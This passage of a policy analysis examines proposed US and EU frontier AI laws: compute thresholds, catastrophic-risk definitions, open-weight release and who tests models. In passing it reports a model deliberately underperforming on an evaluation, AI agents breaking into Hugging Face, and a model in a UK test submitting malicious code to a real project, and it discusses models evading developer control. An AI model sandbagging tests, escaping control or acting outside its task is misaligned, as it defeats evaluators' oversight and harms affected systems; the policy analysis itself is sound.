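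The Hugging Face attack made even people close to the subject revise their expectations. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. The investigator's surprise is informative because they study such behavior for a living. Their suggestion that there may be no further warning is another forecast, and it has no date.

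Cable and Gaudette offer skeptics a more modest position that fits the evidence well, which is that today's models mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, only faster. This position supports spending on ordinary defenses, but it is a weak argument against testing models, since a test of cyber ability can measure speed and scale.

### A checklist for a witness's claim

- Ask what the witness has confirmed, what they infer and what they expect. Joyce's testimony shows that a busy executive can keep these apart.
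- Get a date and a measurable outcome for every forecast, and ask what the witness predicted three years ago.
- For a test result, find out who ran it, on which model, with what tools and how many attempts, and whether the safeguards were on.
- When a study found no effect, ask how large an effect it could have missed.
- After an incident, ask who holds the logs and what the investigators were not allowed to examine.
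- Ask what the witness's employer sells, and who pays for the work if Congress follows the advice.
- Trace any striking number to a written report before repeating it. "About 10,000" and "tens of thousands" lead to very different estimates of how often agents misbehave.

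## Deciding which models and which dangers the law covers

A legislature that acts on this testimony has to decide which companies the law will bind and which harms it should prevent. If it leaves both decisions to officials, developers must guess how they will decide. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials apply them evenly.

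### Counting operations

Most drafters start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers can estimate the figure before they begin, because they have to budget for the chips, and an inspector can check it afterwards against the records of the computing cluster. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

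A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one. For each token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

By the rule, training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold that most American drafters use. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold.

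The first developer is not far over the threshold. If it trained on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would use 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover its model, which would probably be only slightly worse.

Size alone is also a poor guide to training compute, because the formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, and many recent models use only a small part of the network for each one. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them at a time. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than half as many as the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model would need.

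### Thresholds in five measures

| Measure | Training compute | Revenue or spending test | Figures in the definition of the gravest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | "Large" developers: over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
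| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | None |

California's law has become the template for other American measures. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way the state implements it to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with different thresholds from California's. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and it set the threshold for the gravest harms at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Gov.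 Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought its terms close to California's.

The European Union added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act late in the drafting, in what CSIS describes as a scramble. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower than California's, but the developer may argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its benchmark results or number of users. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below California's.

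Drafting errors can undo a carefully chosen threshold. The FRONTIER Act text dated July 22 prints its compute threshold as "10✖26", apparently meaning 10^26, but literally only 260 operations. Regulators are unlikely to enforce the literal figure. The same text also adds an affiliate's revenue to a developer's only where one controls the other "through an intermediary", so a lawyer might argue that a directly owned subsidiary's revenue doesn't count. Anyone relying on the July figures should check them against Trahan's newer November revision.

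### Revenue, spending and tiers

A compute threshold alone would put the same duties on a university consortium as on Google. Drafters therefore add a financial test to reserve the expensive duties for companies that can afford them. The simplest test is annual revenue. According to Roll Call, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used California's figure of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

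Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory funded by investors, which can spend billions on training before it sells anything, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. Seven weeks after the June draft, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had replaced the single revenue test with tiers based on both revenue and spending. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers must also have a government-licensed private evaluator, called an independent verification organization, assess whether their precautions are adequate. The post puts about five companies in the top tier.

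The new test still has a gap, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to count as "large". One that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing is not covered, since its revenue is below $50 million. Requiring only one of the conditions would cover it, but would also cover some companies with big sales and modest AI budgets. A smaller change would be to drop the revenue condition for developers whose spending is above some higher figure.

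Tiers also help the government identify who is developing frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of developers in the two upper tiers and require those developers to disclose their ultimate owners to the Commerce Department. No federal list exists now, so officials have to rely on what companies announce.

### Why a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better data, network designs and training methods. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the eight-month rate continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. Even if each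 halving takes 14 months, the requirement will fall to less than a third in two years.

Computation after the main training run also weakens the legal threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for good answers, but they don't count the computation used to run the finished model. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can therefore raise a model's success rate considerably without bringing it closer to the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model can write a million tokens of reasoning with 1.4 × 10^17 operations. Its user could do that 45 million times before matching the computation used in training.

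Distillation creates a similar gap. A distilled model may need little compute because its developer builds on the results of someone else's expensive training run. New York's original bill addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

Gov. Gavin Newsom made a related objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection still applies, but SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less harm, whether it covers too many models or too few.

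#### Powers to move the line

Drafters usually respond by letting somebody change the number later. The measures differ a good deal in who that is:

- The European Commission can amend its threshold in either direction as algorithms and hardware improve.
- California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.
- Under the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.
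- The FRONTIER Act's July text would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation, but never lower them.

The FRONTIER Act tells the official, who can only raise the threshold, to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, the official would have to go back to Congress to get it covered. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and there is a case for keeping it narrow. Cheaper chips will bring 10^26 operations within reach of many more companies, some of them harmless, and an agency that can only raise the threshold can't extend its authority to small firms. But a power to move the threshold both ways, with a floor set by Congress,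 would protect small firms almost as well. The bill also requires a review only every two years, and three of Epoch's halvings could occur between reviews.

#### Covering models by ability

Lawmakers could avoid the proxy and cover any model that can do certain dangerous things. Companies already do something similar with the thresholds in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these thresholds as a common element of the policies of 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver and G42.

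Basing a law's coverage on a model's abilities is circular, because someone must test the model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A developer that wants to stay outside the law also has a reason to test badly, by giving the model few tools or little time. The model itself may deliberately underperform, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on Apollo's arithmetic test.

A workable compromise is to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which precautions they need. The compute threshold then only has to be roughly right. If it is too low, some harmless models go through unnecessary tests, which is acceptable if the tests are short. Setting it too high is more serious, because models that need testing are missed. The European threshold of 10^25 is therefore a better choice than 10^26, provided that models with unremarkable results are quickly exempted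 from further requirements. A reserve power to designate models below the threshold would still be useful for distilled or specialized ones.

### Legal definitions of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines the dangers it covers by the amount of harm and its cause. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

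The FRONTIER Act's July text closely follows California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help with. California's wording covers a cyberattack that a model carries out alone. But if a criminal directs the model at every step, that person is providing human oversight, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it does. Witnesses at the House hearing in June 2026 described criminals using AI in this way. The federal wording would cover such help, provided it wasn't publicly available.

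Both texts exclude risks posed by information that is already public in substantially similar form. This exclusion is sensible for a model that repeats a textbook, but harder to apply to one that collects many public facts, puts them in order and tells a beginner why their last attempt failed. A developer could argue that every fact was already on the internet, and a regulator could argue that the advice as a whole was not. The phrase "substantially similar form" does not settle that dispute, so a court would have to.

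The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are political choices, not the result of a calculation. SB 1047 used "mass casualties" or $500 million, and New York began with 100 people. The duty a bill attaches to these numbers matters more. In SB 53, they define the risks a developer must plan for and write about. In a confidential draft that Anthropic showed to members of Congress, similar numbers limit when the government may stop a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that officials could block a release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above those levels from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials can easily require a developer to plan for a scenario with 50 deaths, but they would rarely be able to prove that one is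 imminent.

#### What the numbers leave out

The largest omission is harm spread over many incidents. Suppose criminals use one model to attack 200 hospitals separately, at a cost of $10 million each. The total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the damage threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft of the Great American AI Act left out the state laws' single-incident condition. Without that condition, a court could have added such losses together. The draft's authors restored it in the FRONTIER Act.

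Some losses are not property damage. The FRONTIER Act excludes falls in share value, and neither text sets a monetary value for a stolen medical record or a week without a working emergency call system. A near miss may cause no measurable harm. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody. Legislators can still treat a near miss as evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers what could foreseeably happen. But the definition doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material", so one developer may treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as material while another ignores it.

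A definition in words avoids these gaps but can cover too much. The EU AI Act describes systemic risk as significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and almost any popular product could have such effects. European officials narrowed the definition in a code of practice for developers, which singles out weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers. No American measure in the table lists manipulation, perhaps because a federal office that judged persuasive speech would soon face First Amendment challenges.

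#### Automated AI research

AI that does AI research is harder to fit into these definitions than the other dangers because it doesn't injure anyone directly. The worry is that models could improve their successors faster than people can test them, bringing on every other danger sooner and with less warning. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in the company's current systems. Yet a developer could automate its whole research department without creating a catastrophic risk as SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act defines one, unless someone could trace a foreseeable weapon, crime or loss of control to that automation.

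Bills can address the activity separately, without changing the casualty figures. The SAFE AI Act draft does this by allowing limits on the pace of development. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department study "automated AI development capabilities" and report to Congress. Studying them first is reasonable while nobody agrees on how to measure them, but a report due 360 days after enactment may describe models already obsolete.

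### Narrow and broad lists

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) has the broadest list of dangers among the federal bills. It would require the Energy Department to assess weapons risks, loss of control, and whether AI systems could threaten economic competition and labor markets or undermine civil liberties. These concerns are real, and many voters care more about their jobs than about viruses, but a laboratory cannot measure a model's effect on civil liberties by running it for a week. Evaluators would have to rely on judgment, and developers could fairly complain that they did not know how to pass.

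A narrow list of dangers suits what evaluators can do now, and members of both parties find it easier to accept. But it can become outdated, because legislators base it on the dangers they have already heard about. In October 2026, Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to address this by separating the gravest risks from the rest. Her framework, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would set binding standards for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and "automated improvement and autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments". It covers protections for children and support for workers separately. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the safety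 standards and update them regularly.

The arrangement is sensible, and the last item is a useful addition, since a model's escape from a test can be dangerous before it hurts anyone. But the framework is an outline and sets no compute or casualty threshold. NIST would have to decide which models count as "systems that could cause catastrophic harm".

#### Biological models below the line

Biology shows why the models a law covers need to match the dangers it covers. In December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee about models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, instead of ordinary text. Chatbots might increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. Biological models raise "the ceiling of harm" (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*), because a skilled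 scientist might use one to design a virus worse than anything in nature. Scientists have already used such models to design new shells for viruses and complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The same model that designs a harmless virus for gene therapy could help design one that evades vaccines.

Almost none of these models come near 10^26 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute published in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about one forty-fifth of the threshold. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, but SB 53 would not cover a similar model even if it were trained on those viruses. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10^23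 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Pannu's proposal instead selects models by what they can do. Congress would authorize CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to define "capabilities of concern" and identify the few biological models that have them. CAISI would review the list at least every six months. It would also develop tests, and the results would determine the precautions. If someone builds a model that can reliably design working viruses, the developer might have to keep its code and weights private. Models not on the list would face no new rules, which matters because many developers in this field are academics without a compliance department.

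Covering models by a list of dangerous abilities suits biology better than any compute threshold, but CAISI would need biologists to make it work, and the list itself would be useful to someone looking for a dangerous ability. Developers would also have to tell CAISI about models that no other reporting duty covers. A lower compute threshold for biological models, like the one in Biden's executive order, could bring those models to CAISI's attention.

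#### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, would apply the same reasoning to every frontier model. It argues that AI has no "common measuring stick", so each company decides for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to jointly define and publish a scale of hazard levels, with safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

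The paper borrows from two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far a release could spread. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola that researchers handle only in sealed laboratories. In both systems the rules get stricter as the hazard grows, and a laboratory director can look up what each level requires. A legislature that adopted such a scale could match its rules to the hazard instead of regulating everything or nothing.

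The comparison's most serious weakness is that a model's ability can change after release, while the plutonium an inspector weighs stays the same weight whatever tools its owner acquires. A model's ability depends on its tools, its instructions and the number of attempts, so a level that officials assign at release could be wrong a few months later. A model may also be excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at virology, and the paper does not settle whether it would then get one level for each danger or one overall. Separate levels would be more accurate and would spare biologists from restrictions that officials had designed to prevent hacking.

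Six months is also very short for five or more parts of government to agree on definitions that developers have been revising for years. They could start from the developers' policies, but would need to replace phrases such as "substantial help" with results that two laboratories could reproduce. Until they did, a federally defined level might only seem more objective than the company judgment it replaced.

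### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them, and a user with modest skills can often train the refusals out of the model. Publication also lets researchers study models closely, lets companies keep their data in-house and reduces dependence on a few suppliers. A law that covers release therefore has to specify whether publishing the weights counts as release.

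The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", and forbids deployment unless the developer takes part in the Energy Department's program and hands over what the department requests. Violators face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer that cooperated could publish the model's weights even after an alarming result. The bill creates a greater difficulty for those who adapt published models, because a covered developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, and no financial test exempts small companies.

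A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball also treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version. This puts responsibility on the person who removed the safeguards, which is fair when that person can be identified and brought to court. It offers little protection against someone who downloads the weights anonymously. The draft distinguishes releasing weights from hosting a model online, so a legislature could at least set different duties for each.

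The SAFE AI Act draft of December 2, 2026 faces the stronger objection that it would end open-weight publication of frontier models, even if it never mentioned open weights. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If a standard required safeguards that determined users couldn't remove, or a way to shut down a dangerous model after release, no developer could meet it once thousands of people had copied the weights.

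The objection assumes that such standards would apply to every frontier model. Regulators could instead test an open-weight model after modifying it as an attacker would, and allow publication if it was still not very dangerous. OpenAI ran a similar test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. A moderately capable open-weight model could pass such a test today. As models improve, fewer of the best ones would pass, so the objection may be premature for weaker models but right about the strongest.

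The sponsors have not directly answered the question about open-weight models. The bill announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office does not mention them. Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", and Beyer asked experts for comments on the text. Cantwell's framework comes closer, with specialized standards for open models that would reduce catastrophic misuse and give developers clear guidance, but it leaves the content of those standards to NIST.

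Neither proposal can do much about weights published abroad. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, and an American rule could stop businesses from offering them but not individuals from downloading them. Supporters of open publication conclude that strict rules would leave open models to China. That argument has some force for models no more dangerous than those already available from China, but it is much weaker for a model that would give attackers an ability no downloadable model yet provides.

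## Choosing who does the testing

After choosing which models to cover, a legislature has to decide who tests them and who judges the results. It can leave testing to developers and require them to publish their findings, assign it to a government body, license private organizations to do it, or place evaluators inside the companies. Most proposals mix these arrangements, because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it.

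| Measure | Who tests or checks | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | The developer |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | The government |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | CAISI and other federal agencies | The government, with the developer's consent |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The developer, an outside auditor and, at the largest companies, a licensed verification organization | The developer |
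| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Private evaluators that certify themselves | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government |
| Six-company commitment, December 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | The developer |

### Developers that test themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer publishes a safety framework, runs the tests that the framework describes, and reports the results when it releases a model. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar report from every frontier developer. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators want a separate disclosure law for certain AI companies, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission.

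Self-testing is quick and cheap for the government, because the developer has the model first and doesn't have to send a copy of the weights to anyone else. Legislators also have templates to work from. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's June blueprint line by line in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan found the blueprint's disclosure rules the most "build-ready" part.

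The company writes the framework and the report, and decides what to redact. Khan points out that "trade secrets" and "security" can cover almost anything. The FRONTIER Act's July text partly addresses this by requiring the developer to justify each redaction and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. An official could then see whether the public version hid a bad result.

The official still couldn't see the result of a test the company never ran, or know what a harder version would have found. A developer could truthfully report a low score on a hacking task after giving its model only one attempt.

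### Government testers

The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by red teams that try to break a model's safeguards as a skilled adversary would. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

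The sponsors argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the program in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a way for the government to keep up with a fast-changing field, though it saw "a handful of small issues".

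#### Classified knowledge

The best reason for choosing the Energy Department is that it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know the right answers, which are secret. A private evaluator without a security clearance can record what the model wrote but can't tell whether it would work.

The government can share some of this knowledge with private companies in a safer form. In August 2025 Anthropic described a project with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Officials wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with the company's engineers, who used it to build a filter for conversations about weapons. In a test on artificial questions, the filter caught about 95% of the dangerous ones. A list like this is enough to build a safeguard,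 but testing the model itself thoroughly still requires cleared staff.

#### CAISI's agreements

CAISI already tests models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The companies supply versions with few or no safeguards. CAISI oversees a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in staff from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The task force looks for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

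The government has not disclosed the terms of the agreements or the benchmarks it will use. CAISI earlier ranked the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against others on nine public benchmarks and one internal test. Any competent laboratory could have run the public benchmarks. CAISI is more useful when it has access to something other laboratories lack, such as classified knowledge or a model without safeguards.

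The DeepLearning.AI article opposes compulsory government tests, arguing that they would slow American developers and that the market is better placed to produce good tests. The first objection depends on how long the tests take, since a short test would delay a developer very little. The second is weaker for the dangers these laws cover, because few customers will pay to learn whether a model could help a stranger make a virus, even though they will pay to learn whether it writes good code.

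#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a larger role. Once the center had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend precautions but could not block a release. It would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine security, internal use of models and progress toward AI that improves itself. A separate auditor would check each year whether the developer was following its own framework.

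OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. The argument is sound for testing for weapons risks. It also suits OpenAI, which would answer to one federal evaluator that lacked the power to stop it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews.

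#### Staff and money

Khan estimates that running evaluations is fairly cheap, because using a model takes far less computing power than training it. The larger costs are specialists and secure computing facilities. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including overhead, CAISI's $15 million would pay for 37 people. The $100 million in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would pay for 250, which could be enough to test the models of a handful of developers.

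Hiring them would be hard because ordinary federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000, and a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI the flexible hiring powers that the government used for its semiconductor program. Khan replies that these powers would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. Many of the best candidates would also come from the companies CAISI tests, and might hope to go back. Khan therefore wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods, which the blueprint doesn't mention.

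#### Politics and mistakes

A government tester depends on elected politicians rather than on developers' fees. In March 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's models from military use after the company tried to limit how the armed forces used them. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a tester under the same administration would give it a bad grade. The tester might also favor a rival with friends in the White House. Publishing the test methods would help reduce this risk, as would a director whom the president could not remove without cause, though courts have recently been skeptical of such protections.

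Government testers can also make damaging mistakes. In July, a model in a UK AISI test submitted malicious code to a real software project. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. Decisions about how hard to test a model would often be exempt for that reason.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a polio vaccine to proceed because officials had allegedly licensed the product without first obtaining safety data the rules required. A law that listed compulsory tests would therefore give victims a better chance in court than one that left the choice of tests to officials. It would also give the agency a reason to ask Congress for vaguer duties.

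In *AI Doesn't Need Regulator, It Needs Referee*, Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes that CAISI define the industry's best practices for each category of risk and identify the models that meet them. The developers of those models would gain protection from liability under state law for that category. This protection might encourage companies to compete on safety, but if CAISI approved a dangerous model by mistake, people harmed by the model could lose their claim against the developer.

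### Licensed private evaluators

The FRONTIER Act sets different rules for its two outside checks. The annual auditor, who checks whether a large developer followed its own framework, needs relevant experience but no license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

A company could pass the audit by following a poor framework. For the very largest developers, the independent verification organization's judgment of whether the precautions are adequate therefore matters more.

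To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and give the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, methods and staff, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would then monitor its developer client continuously and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

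The department could revoke the license if the organization departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It could also do so if a model the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate protections. The organization would have a defense if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

Sen. Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent verification organizations, within its system of government approval before release.

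Supporters hope that private organizations will hire faster and pay better than a government agency. An opinion piece on the June draft, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, called these organizations' work "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The comparison makes AI testing sound more mature than it is. Car safety engineers can repeat a crash under the same conditions with standard dummies and barriers, while AI evaluators still disagree about what the standard tests should be.

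#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal has much looser rules for evaluators. Under the draft bill it circulated in October 2026, registered private evaluators would assess models and company practices for catastrophic risk, and developers could pay them. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

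Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The prediction is convincing because a developer could hire a lenient evaluator and still comply with the law.

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's fear of an administration that had already targeted it. The fear has some basis, because an official who can license evaluators can also reject a good one for political reasons. But Congress could limit that power without removing standards altogether, by requiring published criteria and allowing appeals to a court. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

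Anthropic had earlier been more willing to trust officials. Khan notes that in June the company proposed a testing system modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block a model that failed.

#### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would hire them by December 31 and would also form internal safety teams (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September.

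The companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so a company could pick a firm that expects little of those controls. The commitment still has some value because it will show how many firms can do this work and what they charge, which Congress doesn't know.

### Who pays, who picks and who can dismiss

The FRONTIER Act requires verification organizations to be independent of the AI industry, but the industry would pay their fees, and only about five companies would have to hire one. If five organizations win licenses and each gets one client, an organization that was dismissed would lose all its income from this work. The July text sets no minimum contract term and doesn't require a developer to explain why it changed organizations, though regulators could add such rules.

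Financial audit offers a precedent. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Andersen still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors now choose a listed company's auditor, and the auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge of the audit must step aside after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies.

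These rules reduced the conflict of interest but did not guarantee good audits. The board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the figure is still high for a profession with a century of practice.

The comparison with financial auditing also makes AI verification look easier than it is. Accountants measure profits against detailed standards, while AI evaluators have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. An audit firm has many clients, so it can lose one more easily than an AI evaluator can. A company can correct misstated accounts and compensate shareholders, but correcting a faulty AI evaluation would not undo a pandemic.

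A legislature could apply the principle and go further than the accounting rules do. Developers would pay into a fund, and the Commerce Department would assign each one an evaluator for a fixed term of perhaps three years. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a real conflict of interest, but not because the evaluator is strict. Khan also suggests rotating evaluators and selecting them independently. The FRONTIER Act already lets the department collect fees from large developers to run its register, so a second fee would not be a large addition.

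Refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no fee, but the hope of future invitations affected some of their drafting. An evaluator sent in under a legal mandate doesn't have to worry about being invited back.

#### Immunity for verification organizations

The July text would protect licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require. They could not recover the cost of a destroyed business. The text takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that shields vaccine makers and others during public health emergencies.

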